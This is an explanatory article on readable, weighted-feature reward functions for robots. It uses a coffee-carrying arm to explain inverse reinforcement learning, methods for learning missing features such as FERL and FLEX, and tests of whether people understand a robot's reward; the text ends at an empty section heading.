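# Readable reward functions for robots: inspecting and correcting what a robot is trying to do

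## How a robot's objective is written as weighted features

A reward function is a rule that scores how well a robot is doing, and the robot chooses behaviour with a high score. Robotics researchers often write this rule as a weighted sum of a few features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour that a person could name, such as the tilt of a cup or its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts.

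A rule of this kind is short enough to print on a screen, which has raised the hope that someone with no training in robotics could read what a robot is trying to do, see that one weight is wrong, change it, and afterwards know when to leave the robot alone and when to step in. The arithmetic behind the rule is easy, but whether people can do the rest needs to be tested in experiments.

### The coffee task in numbers

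Much of the research uses the same household scene, in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) built the experiments in *Physical Interaction as Communication* around this scene, using a real arm that people could push. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still use it in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where they simulate an arm carrying coffee among a laptop, a person and four objects irrelevant to the task (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). They define four relevant features exactly: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance from the hand to the person, the height of the hand above the table, and how upright the cup is, measured by how closely the hand's vertical axis lines up with the true vertical. A program can compute each feature from the position of the arm at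 a single instant.

A trajectory, written ξ, is the full path of the arm from start to finish. Adding up a feature's value along the trajectory gives its feature total, Φ. The reward of the whole trajectory is then

R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ)

where θ is the list of weights and the dot means: multiply each feature total by its weight, then add the results. A positive weight favours more of a feature and a negative weight favours less. The robot's planning software searches for the trajectory with the highest R, and the arm follows it.

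Suppose the reward has three features: uprightness (weight 0.6), distance from the laptop (0.1) and closeness to the table (0.3). Suppose also that the arm can take either route A, which passes over the laptop, or route B, which goes round it. The feature totals below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Weight | Route A (over the laptop) | Route B (round it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
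| Distance from the laptop | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Closeness to the table | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Reward** | | **0.80** | **0.75** |
| **Reward if the laptop weight is 0.3** | | **0.84** | **0.93** |

Route A scores 0.54 for uprightness, 0.02 for avoiding the laptop and 0.24 for the table, for a total of 0.80. Route B scores 0.48, 0.09 and 0.18, for a total of 0.75. The robot takes Route A and carries hot coffee over the laptop, because the reward for avoiding the laptop is too small to outweigh Route A's higher scores on the other two features. Raising the laptop weight from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the totals to 0.84 for Route A and 0.93 for Route B, so the robot goes around the laptop.

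Even in this toy case, the effects of the weights may surprise a person reading them. The routes tie at a laptop weight of about 0.17, so raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 has no visible effect, but raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 reroutes the arm. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since doubling all three leaves the choice of route unchanged. Editing one weight can also change the other features, because the robot picks whole routes and cannot combine the laptop score of one with the uprightness of the other. On route B, the cup tilts a little more and travels higher above the table. The sum does not include the person at the table, so no setting of these three weights will make the robot keep its distance from that person's lap.

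### Learning the weights from people

Few people could give the exact weight, such as 0.3, that a robot should place on their laptop, so robots usually infer the weights from what people do. This process is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward, whereas *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem of finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour. That behaviour is usually a demonstration, a complete example of the task that a person gives to the robot. The robot could also copy the demonstration directly, but *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) points out that copying captures which action goes with which situation and leaves out why. A robot with a learned reward can plan for a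 table it has never seen.

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell identified as the central difficulty in inferring a reward. A reward with every weight at zero fits any behaviour, because it makes all trajectories equally good. In the coffee task, any laptop weight above 0.17 explains why a person goes round the laptop. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that this ambiguity need not hurt performance. Its algorithm produces behaviour nearly as good as the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The ambiguity is still a problem for anyone who wants to read the weights, because a robot can behave well on the tables where it learned and have weights that don't match what its teacher cares about.

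People also make mistakes, and a robot that took every demonstration as perfect would learn the mistakes along with the rest. The standard remedy is to model the person as noisily rational, that is, as someone who tends towards better trajectories without always managing the best one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived such a model by asking for the probability distribution that matches the feature totals seen in the demonstrations and assumes nothing beyond them. In its common form, the probability that a person produces trajectory ξ is

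P(ξ) ∝ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and exp is the exponential function, so each increase in reward multiplies the probability. The parameter β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best trajectory approaches 1.

A person whose true weights include 0.3 for the laptop scores route B 0.09 higher than route A. This person demonstrates route B about 71 per cent of the time if β is 10, and 99 per cent of the time if β is 50. A robot can use the same model in reverse to infer the weights from demonstrations. Suppose it starts out treating laptop weights of 0.1 and 0.3 as equally likely, then sees one demonstration of route B. Bayes' rule reweighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. If the robot assumes β = 10, the probability of 0.3 rises to 65 per cent, and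 three such demonstrations raise it to 87 per cent. If the robot assumes β = 50, a single demonstration raises it to 93 per cent, which is a problem if the person's hand slipped.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied this danger in simulated grid worlds and with real people in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022). Researchers had often left β at 1 or picked a value by rule of thumb. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high does much more harm than setting it too low, because the robot grows confident in errors. They recommend fitting β to each kind of feedback by first asking people to act on a reward the robot already knows. Where that is impossible, they recommend erring on the low side.

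A single number for noise still cannot describe errors that consistently go in one direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby prize because a better one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby prize must be worth nearly as much as the better one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer models of human choice for reasons like these. Noisy rationality remains the default model, partly because the same formula lets a robot learn from many kinds of teaching, including corrections (changes a person makes to what the robot is doing, by push, word or edit) and preference queries, in which the robot shows two trajectories and asks which is better.

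Weights learned this way can be very easy to read. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. They then converted the weights into seconds, so that each kind of turn and each mile of local road had a value in time, and every additional road segment counted as 1.4 seconds. The model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that chose the fastest route. Any driver could read such a list and object to an entry, though Ziebart and colleagues did not test whether drivers would.

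### Rewards with no named parts

Much recent work on robot rewards doesn't require anyone to list features. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that take a video of a robot's whole attempt and the written instruction, and score progress from 1 to 5. The larger network has 8 billion parameters, and real robots that learned from its scores did better than those that learned from the scores of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model. According to the survey in *Dream2Reward* (2026), other recent large reward models also score progress, preference or success. If such a network gives 4 out of 5 to a video in which the cup passes over the laptop, it has no separate laptop weight that a person could inspect or raise.

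Networks that learn a reward from raw sensor readings also need a lot of data. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who demonstrates keeping the cup away from a laptop. Without features to narrow the search, the robot could just as easily conclude that the person likes the cup upright or enjoys curved paths, and only a great many varied demonstrations would rule out those explanations. Weighted sums are therefore still used when one user teaches one robot. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that a robot that must learn from the little data a user can supply on the spot has to search a small space of possible rewards. However, somebody must choose the features, and Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible to list them all in advance for most real tasks.

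The weighted sum can be modular and interpretable in ways the network is not. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call a model modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of its workings independently of the rest. The coffee reward is modular because each term, such as the laptop term, has a feature, a weight and a contribution to the total that anyone can read separately. "Interpretable" is a looser word. For a robot's reward, the useful sense is the stricter one that Murdoch and colleagues call simulatable, meaning that the intended reader can work through the whole decision in their head and tell from the features and weights which trajectory the robot will take. The coffee reward meets this standard only if the reader can also picture the routes and estimate their feature totals.

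The best argument for modularity comes from medicine. Murdoch and colleagues recount how a model was built to predict pneumonia deaths as a sum of separate curves, fitted to data from 14,199 patients. Researchers read the curves and saw that the model treated asthma as protective. Asthmatic patients had survived because hospitals treated them aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given them low priority. The researchers corrected that part of the model. But they were specialists with time to study it and enough medical knowledge to be suspicious, and someone using a robot in a kitchen has neither the time nor the expertise.

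Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes the reputation of weighted sums for transparency, arguing that a linear model with enough features is less transparent than a compact neural network. Weights also depend on which other features the model includes. For example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The coffee robot can have the same problem. If its teachers steer wide of the laptop because someone is sitting behind it, and the robot has no feature for people, it will attribute their caution to the laptop. The display will then show a high laptop weight, which accurately reports the robot's reward but misrepresents what the teachers cared about.

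### Four links between reading a reward and relying on a robot

The hope that readable rewards lead to well-placed trust depends on four claims: people understand the reward they are shown, they find what is wrong with it, their corrections fix the fault, and their reliance on the robot (whether they step in or let it act) then matches how reliable it is. Each claim can be true even when the next is false.

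People who understand a reward function may still miss its faults. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that people who know every feature and weight may still be unable to work out the resulting plan. Someone could know that the weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and still not expect the cup to pass over the laptop, because that also depends on the feature totals of the available routes.

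A person who has found the fault may still fail to fix it. Losey and colleagues simulated a user who wanted the cup lower and pushed the robot's arm down, but whose pushes also moved it towards the user's body. When the robot adjusted the weight of every feature that a push changed, it learned the wrong weight for distance from the user. The user then had to intervene at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when the robot adjusted only the weight of the feature that had changed most.

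A successful repair also doesn't guarantee that people will rely on the robot sensibly. Lipton observes that people deciding whether to hand over control should care about which cases a model gets right as well as how many. Someone who has raised the laptop weight to 0.3 and watched the arm swing wide may then trust it near a sleeping cat, even though the robot has no feature for cats. Someone else may keep a hand on the stop button along a route that the robot now handles perfectly. Neither person has appropriate trust, which researchers can measure only by comparing when people step in with when they needed to.

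People can also improve a robot's behavior by correcting it without reading its reward weights. In Losey and colleagues' experiments, participants saw the path the robot arm should take and pushed the arm toward it, with no need to read the weights. So a robot's improvement after people correct it doesn't prove that a readable reward helped them. Showing that requires a comparison with people who made corrections without a readable reward.

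## Choosing the features and adding one that is missing

Someone reading the coffee reward can spot a laptop weight that looks too low, but nothing on the screen shows that the reward lacks a feature for the person at the table. The choice of features therefore determines which faults a reader can find.

### Who writes the features

In early work on learning rewards, engineers wrote the features by hand. The details of a feature's formula can matter as much as its name. For JACO, a seven-jointed robot arm, Bobu and colleagues defined a laptop feature as max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and the laptop. The feature is highest directly above the laptop and is zero from 30 centimetres outwards, so it gives the robot no reason to pass at two metres rather than 31 centimetres. Their feature for a nearby person covers a zone that reaches three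 times as far in front of the person as to the side. An engineer can set such shapes exactly, but only by trial and error, and has to guess before delivery what each household will care about.

A language model can make some of those guesses from general knowledge. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a system that starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal. The robot fits its weights to a person's demonstrations and plans its best trajectory. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then receives that trajectory and one of the demonstrations as lists of numbers, along with a description of the task. It names one feature that would explain the difference and writes the code to compute it. The robot adds the feature to its sum, fits the weights again and repeats the cycle until its trajectory is close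 enough to the demonstration.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated JACO arm carrying coffee, with one feature missing at a time. They compared it with two shortcuts. In one, GPT-4o listed every feature it considered relevant at the start, and in the other it also chose the weights. The scores below are from tests in which the goal had moved since the demonstration, where 1 is the best possible trajectory and 0 is the worst.

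| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Uprightness of the cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

These averages come from three random seeds, with standard errors as high as 0.17, so only the laptop result is a clear win. The comparison also favours ALGAE, because the model that set its own weights was given a description of the task but no demonstrations. Still, Peng and colleagues saw that the shortcuts did badly because GPT-4o tended to add irrelevant features when it had to produce everything at once. For Spot, a legged robot with an arm, it included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene. Such a long list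 is also hard to read, as we would expect from Lipton's objection to large linear models. ALGAE keeps the list short by adding one feature at a time, but to decide when to stop, the experimenters compared trajectories using the true list of features, which a robot in a kitchen would not have.

ALGAE can only add features, so its list of features grows with each correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, which can also broaden or remove them. If a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a laptop feature, widen it to cover all electronics and drop a feature for an irrelevant wooden bowl. FLEX scored at least 0.91 in all seven simulated navigation scenarios, while ALGAE's score fell to 0.59 when a feature needed broadening. In sequences of five corrections on a simulated arm, FLEX usually had the right reward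 after one or two, while the other systems got worse as they accumulated useless features.

Twelve participants then typed their own corrections for FLEX, for ALGAE and for a system that starts with an exhaustive list and deletes items from it. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for understanding their intent (p = .006) and for task performance (p = .035). They were comparing a simulated arm's movement with the desired one, so their ratings measure the arm's behaviour, not whether they could have read the edited list. Both ALGAE and FLEX used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and newer models would probably write better features. But a model can't infer from general knowledge that one user wants the cup kept away from a particular chair, and FLEX's developers acknowledge that it breaks down on personal or counterintuitive preferences.

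A language model can also help without writing any features. In *Masked IRL* (2025), the language model marks which parts of the robot's raw input matter for an instruction and clarifies ambiguous wording. A trained reward model computes the reward. A person could check which parts the language model had marked, but there would be no laptop weight to change.

### Sums, trees and programs

Suppose a user cares about the laptop only when the cup is full. The coffee reward cannot express this, because its laptop term adds the same amount whether or not the cup is full. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions with a score at the end of each path, can represent this preference. The first question could be whether the hand is within 30 centimetres of the laptop, and the second whether the cup is full. A reader could then change the 30-centimetre threshold, replace a question or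 alter a score.

Trees are much worse at gradual trade-offs. A hand 29 centimetres from the laptop gets the same score as a hand directly above it unless someone adds more questions. A tree that splits four features into three ranges each can have 81 endings. Adding a feature is also awkward. A new term for cats in a weighted sum leaves the other terms unchanged, but when a new question is added to a tree, every score beneath it may need to change.

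Bobu and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to learn rewards with this kind of structure. The first trained regression trees, which are decision trees that output numbers, to tell expert trajectories from others. It could handle continuous movement, but engineers still had to supply the basic features, and it did badly when the demonstrators were not experts. The second combined simple features using logical operators such as "and", which worked in small worlds divided into squares but does not suit a moving arm. Both findings concern the robot's performance, not whether a user could edit such a reward.

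A reward written as a program is the most flexible form because it can contain sums, questions and anything else. Someone who can program may change any line, but everyone else has to ask a language model for the change and trust that it altered nothing else. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* illustrates this risk in one of its comparisons. When GPT-4o rewrote the whole feature list in a single step, it scored only 0.64 on the simplest job, adding one feature, but 0.99 when it had to add features and remove others. Splitting the rewrite into separate operations gave 1.00 on both jobs. In that test GPT-4o edited only the features, and the robot learned the weights from demonstrations. Editing a complete reward program would give GPT-4o more opportunities to make mistakes.

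The weighted sum lets an ordinary user make small, local edits. However, a condition such as "only when the cup is full" has to go inside a feature, where a reader may not see it.

### Noticing that a push fits none of the features

Someone has to notice that a feature is missing before anyone can add it. Suppose a robot carrying a cup has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from the person, and the person pushes the arm away from their body. The push also happens to lower the robot's hand a little. If the robot assumes that its existing features explain every push, it will infer that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

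Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that the robot should first check how efficient the push was. If the person had wanted the cup lower, a push straight down would have done the job with less effort. The robot works out how the push changed its feature totals and searches for the gentlest push, u*, that would have produced the same change. It then compares the effort of u* with that of the person's actual push, u:

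β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push and k is the number of independent directions a push can have. β̂ estimates β, which represents a person's consistency in the noisily rational model. In a simplified case with two directions, k is 2. Suppose a person pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. The squared effort is 10, but a push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the hand just as far with a squared effort of 1, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × 9), or about 0.11. If the sideways part had been only 0.3 units, β̂ would have been about 11.

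A low β̂ suggests that no setting of the weights explains the push well. To use this in learning, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and compared β̂ for pushes that matched one of the robot's features with β̂ for pushes that did not. The robot can then use the β̂ of a new push to estimate the probability that the push concerns one of its features. It changes its weights as usual when that probability is high and changes them less when the probability is low, and it would not change them at all if the probability were zero.

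The recordings came from 12 people who pushed a JACO arm as it carried a cup, to change its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during this stage, so the researchers could calculate afterwards what β̂ would have been if the robot had only some of the features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to change (p = .0017), and stayed close to zero when it did not. Pushes that matched none of the robot's features still shifted the totals of the features it did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false conclusions from these.

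In a second study, also with 12 participants, the robot used the method while carrying out the task. It started with the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and it either had the relevant feature or lacked it. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot stayed closer to the desired feature totals than a robot that trusted every push (p = .001), but there was no detectable difference when the feature was present (p = .9991). Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the cautious robot (p = .0046). They did not rate it higher for doing the task the way they wanted, perhaps because a robot that disregards a push it cannot explain still has not done what the person asked.

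*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea from pushes to demonstrations. The robot can't compare a demonstration with a gentlest alternative as it does a push, so it considers combinations of weights and β. If even the best weights explain the demonstration only with a low β, the robot becomes less confident in its features.

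Low confidence can have causes other than a missing feature. A clumsy push by someone who did want the cup lower is also inefficient, and so is an accidental knock. The estimate protects the weights the robot already has, but it does not identify a missing feature or prove that one is missing. It also does not help when the robot has the right feature but its teachers never made clear how much weight to give it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses that problem.

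### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

A robot that can only discount a push must either carry on as before or stop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, a method in which the robot can also ask the person to teach it the missing feature, which it does when β̂ falls below a threshold. To teach it about the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The recorded movement is called a feature trace, and the feature's value should decrease steadily along it. The person gives several traces, starting at different heights and moving in different directions.

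People are bad at putting exact numbers on preferences, and a trace asks them only for an order. Each position in it should have a higher feature value than every later position, so a trace of 31 positions supplies 465 ordered pairs and ten such traces supply 4,650. A small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, takes in the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects and outputs a feature value, φ. For two positions s and s′, the probability that s has the higher value is

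P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

If the network gives the earlier position a value of 2 and the later one a value of 1, the probability of the observed order is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the observed order more probable across all the pairs. Each pair has little influence, so an unsteady hand does not affect the result much. The order alone does not put different traces on the same scale, so training also pulls the starting points of all traces towards one high value and the end points towards one low value. A person who cannot start at the strongest point or finish at the weakest can say roughly where on the scale the trace begins and ends.

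The robot then adds the trained network to the sum as a new feature with an initial weight of zero. It uses the earlier push it could not explain to set this weight, then replans its trajectory. The feature's value is high near the laptop, so the weight becomes negative if the robot should keep its distance.

In the first experiments, an expert who knew how the method worked taught six features using a real JACO arm. The researchers checked each feature at 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from any trace. The method learned height above the table and distance from the laptop well from only four traces. A more complicated feature, which penalised moving over either of two objects or between them, needed more traces and matched the intended shape only roughly.

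The researchers then removed one needed feature from the robot's reward and had the expert teach the robot that feature. For comparison, they trained a larger network to learn the reward from demonstrations, using the same known features and more data. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested (p < .0001). Its trajectories also scored better on the true reward over 100 new start-goal pairs (p = .0001).

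The user study took place during the pandemic, so the 12 participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. All had technical backgrounds, and 11 were men. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces for each of three others: the laptop, the space around a person and height above the table. The errors in their features were far closer to the experts' than to those of untrained networks. The difference from the experts was not significant (p = .0964), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. When a user-taught feature joined those the robot already had, the resulting reward was still more accurate than the one learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm (p < .0001).

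That advantage disappeared in the 2022 extension, where Bobu and colleagues built rewards entirely from user-taught features and found no significant improvement over the network trained on demonstrations. Small errors in one feature may do little harm when the others are exact, but more when all of them are noisy. The users also had a harder task than the expert because they worked with a mouse instead of holding a real arm, so a better interface might restore the advantage.

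Even the favourable result covers only part of what a user at home would have to do. Experts gave the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights, and the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Participants did not have to work out from their own annoyance with the robot what its reward lacked, or decide whether giving ten traces was worth the effort.

### A network with a name attached

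Once a user has taught the feature, the screen can show "laptop" with a weight beside it, and the weight is as easy to change as it would be for a feature that an engineer wrote. The reward is also still modular, since the laptop keeps its own term. However, a programmer can read the engineer's version, max(0.3 − d, 0), and see that the laptop stops affecting the reward at 30 centimetres, while the taught version consists of roughly 6,000 numbers that can't be read this way.

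The label may also be wrong. If the laptop sat in the same place during every trace, the network could have learned to avoid a spot on the table and would keep avoiding it after someone moved the laptop. The FERL researchers tested for this by moving the laptop, and collected 40 traces for the test instead of the usual 20. They also found that a network given both positions and orientations picked up accidental correlations between them, so they gave each network only one of the two. This worked because they already knew whether the feature was about position or tilt. A household robot would have to find that out, and the user would see the label "laptop" even if the robot got it wrong.

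People can look at what such a network does even though they cannot read it. Participants in the user study saw three-dimensional plots in which colour showed the feature's value at each position of the arm. Afterwards, they tended to be more confident that they had taught well. The better teachers had been more confident even before they saw the plots (p = .001). Participants knew what they had meant to teach, which made a bad plot easier for them to recognise than it would be for another member of the household, who would have only the feature's name and the plot.

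When a feature is a neural network with a name, people can still read its weight, but they have to test the feature itself. Features written by a language model are easier to inspect because a programmer can read the code, but it can still be unclear what a word in that code covers. For example, when FLEX widens "laptop" to "electronics", the result depends on which objects in the room have matching descriptions, and the user may never see that list.

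### Naming the reason for an interruption

Guiding an arm ten times is a lot of work for someone who only wants to correct one behaviour, such as the robot pointing a knife at them. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025), the user instead intervenes when the robot makes a mistake, and the robot infers a feature that describes the failure and uses it to correct its behaviour.

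The researchers had set out a design for this a year earlier in *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024). A neural network receives the movements of the robot and surrounding objects, along with the moment of the interruption, and picks a feature from a fixed list. The list came from 13 pilot participants who watched a Spot robot do chores such as loading a dishwasher and sweeping up glass. They said they interrupted because of an object's orientation, its position relative to other objects, or the robot's speed. The robot tells the user its guess by filling in the template "I think you interrupted because of X." After an interruption over the knife, X would be the knife's orientation.

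In this design, the feature becomes an extra input to a network that copies demonstrations, rather than a term in a weighted sum, so the user has no knife weight to raise. The user can read the robot's account of one failure and tell the robot whether it is correct, but has no list of what the robot is trying to do in general.

In the 2025 evaluation, each of the 48 participants saw only one version of the robot attempt household tasks. The robot performed better with features than without them, and participants gave it better ratings for workload, usability and trust. The higher trust could come from the better performance or from hearing an explanation of any kind. The comparison with a featureless robot cannot separate these two causes, but the 2024 plan included a condition that would, in which the robot deliberately names and uses the wrong feature. A higher trust rating also does not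 show that people stepped in at the right moments. The planned count of interventions would measure that more directly.

The pilot also showed a problem with relying on interruptions. Many participants stopped the robot only after the damage was done, for instance after it had swept all the glass onto the floor, and some did not mind when it bumped into things. A late interruption reveals little about its cause if timing is the main clue. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues planned to add a warning button so people could signal trouble without stopping the robot.

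### Features that depend on context

The user who worries about the laptop only when the cup is full needs a feature that changes with the situation. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weighted sum and put the condition inside the feature. Their calibrated feature is a small network that adjusts the value of an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, based on the state of the whole scene. With the stove off, every distance should get the same value, and as the stove heats up, distance should start to matter. The weight, which reflects how much the user values safety against speed, can stay the same.

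To learn such a feature, the robot shows the user two situations and asks which better respects that one feature, or whether they are equal. A user thinking about the laptop would prefer an empty mug beside it to a full one. The network learns from these answers with the same pairwise formula that FERL applies to positions along a trace.

In simulations with a JACO arm and artificial users, rewards built on calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference queries as rewards built on networks trained across many tasks. With only five to ten queries, they were up to 15 per cent more accurate. These counts exclude an earlier stage in which every method received 100 or 300 answers to train its features, so a new user would have to answer far more than ten questions before seeing the benefit. However, the calibrated features can be reused in later tasks.

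Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then tried the method in person. They taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person and how the stove's heat should affect the distance kept from it, by answering 100 questions about each. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature: the original, and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated every trained version as closer to their preferences than the original (p < .05). They also rated the 50-answer version above the 25-answer one, but ratings levelled off after 50 answers.

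The participants also wanted different things. For distance from a person, six of the 12 had broadly the same preference, and the other six split into five variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something else. A single rule about knives would have suited about half of these people, whether an engineer wrote it or a language model generated it as common sense.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that letting users inspect what they have taught supports appropriate trust. Their participants recognised their own preferences in the interface, which is a necessary step, but the study did not require them to rely on a robot. In the simulations, some features failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty, and with a full cup the laptop feature gave low values almost everywhere. A screen that showed only the laptop's weight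 would reveal neither this fault nor that the feature should depend on how full the cup is. To check the feature, the user would need to compare its values for an empty cup and a full one.

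## Showing the objective to a person

Even when a reward has the right features, a user still has to find out how the robot weighs them. A designer can list the features and their weights, merge features into broader groups, show how the robot typically behaves, or break down a single decision by what each feature contributed.

### What each display offers

For the coffee robot, the list would give uprightness a weight of 0.6, closeness to the table 0.3 and distance from the laptop 0.1. The list is complete, and a user can see where to change a weight. However, the reader has to work out what the robot will do, and the sizes of the weights can mislead anyone who does not know how the designer scaled the features. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated car a weight of −64 for closeness to other cars, while its other four weights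 were all between −1 and 0. A passenger reading that list would probably expect an extremely timid car, but Huang and colleagues chose these weights to produce one that is not overly cautious. They had rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 and left closeness on its own scale, so the −64 cannot be compared with the rest. The size of a weight also depends on the units. If a designer measures the distance from the laptop in centimetres instead of metres, the weight has to shrink a hundredfold to keep the robot's behaviour the same.

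Grouping features gives the user a shorter list to read, but it hides differences within each group. A robot with separate features for a laptop, a phone and a tablet could show a single weight for "electronics". If the laptop's weight is 0.1 and the phone's is 0.5, a user who sees only 0.3 for electronics can't tell that the robot carries coffee over the laptop because the laptop's own weight is so low.

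A robot can also show people its behaviour instead of a list of reward weights. Someone who watches it carry the cup over the laptop sees immediately what they would have had to work out from the weights. Huang and colleagues argue that users don't need to be able to write down the reward, only to have a feel for the trade-offs behind the robot's behaviour. But many different rewards produce the same movement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that people find it hard to predict from a system's trajectories how it will behave in new contexts, and may simply assume that an updated system has improved.

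Reward decomposition breaks down a single decision. The robot multiplies each weight by its feature total and shows the results as bars, one set for each option. In the coffee task, the user could see that route B gains 0.07 over route A on the laptop but loses 0.06 on uprightness and another 0.06 on the table. The bars explain the choice completely because they include the feature totals, which a list of weights omits. But they apply only to this arrangement of the table and would change if someone moved the laptop.

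### Two tests of reward understanding

To compare displays, researchers need to measure reward understanding, or how closely a person's idea of the reward matches the actual one. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used two tests, one about the reward's weights and one about the behaviour that follows from them.

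In the feature ranking test, the person puts the features in order of importance. The researchers split this order into pairs and compare them with the pairs in the true order:

feature ranking = (pairs found in both orders) / (pairs found in either order)

Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the person answers A, C, B. The true pairs are A above B, A above C and B above C. The person's pairs are A above C, A above B and C above B. The two orders share two pairs and contain four different pairs in total, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The test is strict, since swapping two neighbouring features out of three halves the score.

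In the best demonstration test, the person shows what they think the robot should do to earn the highest reward. The researchers score this trajectory with the true reward:

best demonstration = 1 − (R* − R_H) / (R* − R_worst)

R* is the reward of the best possible trajectory, R_H that of the person's trajectory and R_worst that of the worst possible one. If these are 10, 7 and −2, the person fell short by 3 out of a possible 12 and scores 0.75. Because the shortfall is divided by the whole range from best to worst, adding the same number to every trajectory's reward doesn't change the score. Dividing by R* alone would give 0.70, and adding 100 points to every trajectory would raise that to 0.97, even though the robot's choices and the person's understanding had stayed the same.

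A person can do well on one test and badly on the other. Someone may rank the coffee features perfectly (uprightness, then the table, then the laptop) and still not know where the coffee will go, because the ranking is the same whether the laptop's weight is 0.1, which sends the cup over the laptop, or 0.2, which sends it around. Conversely, someone who badly overestimates the laptop's weight may still draw the best route on a table with no laptop, where that weight has no effect.

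A person can also get a high best demonstration score while making the mistake that matters most. With the original weights, route A earns 0.80 and route B earns 0.75. If the worst possible route earns 0.30, a person who expects the robot to take route B scores 0.90, despite being wrong about whether hot coffee will pass over the laptop. The score is high because the test measures lost reward, and route B earns only 0.05 less than route A under the robot's own reward function.

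Sanneman (2023) also found this split between the tests in data for her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*. She proposed four measures of how well a person's reward matches a robot's, tried them on participants and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many scores. The analysis found two components: agreement about features and weights, and agreement about behaviour. A study that reports only one of them therefore measures only part of a person's understanding of a reward.

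### Full lists and groupings

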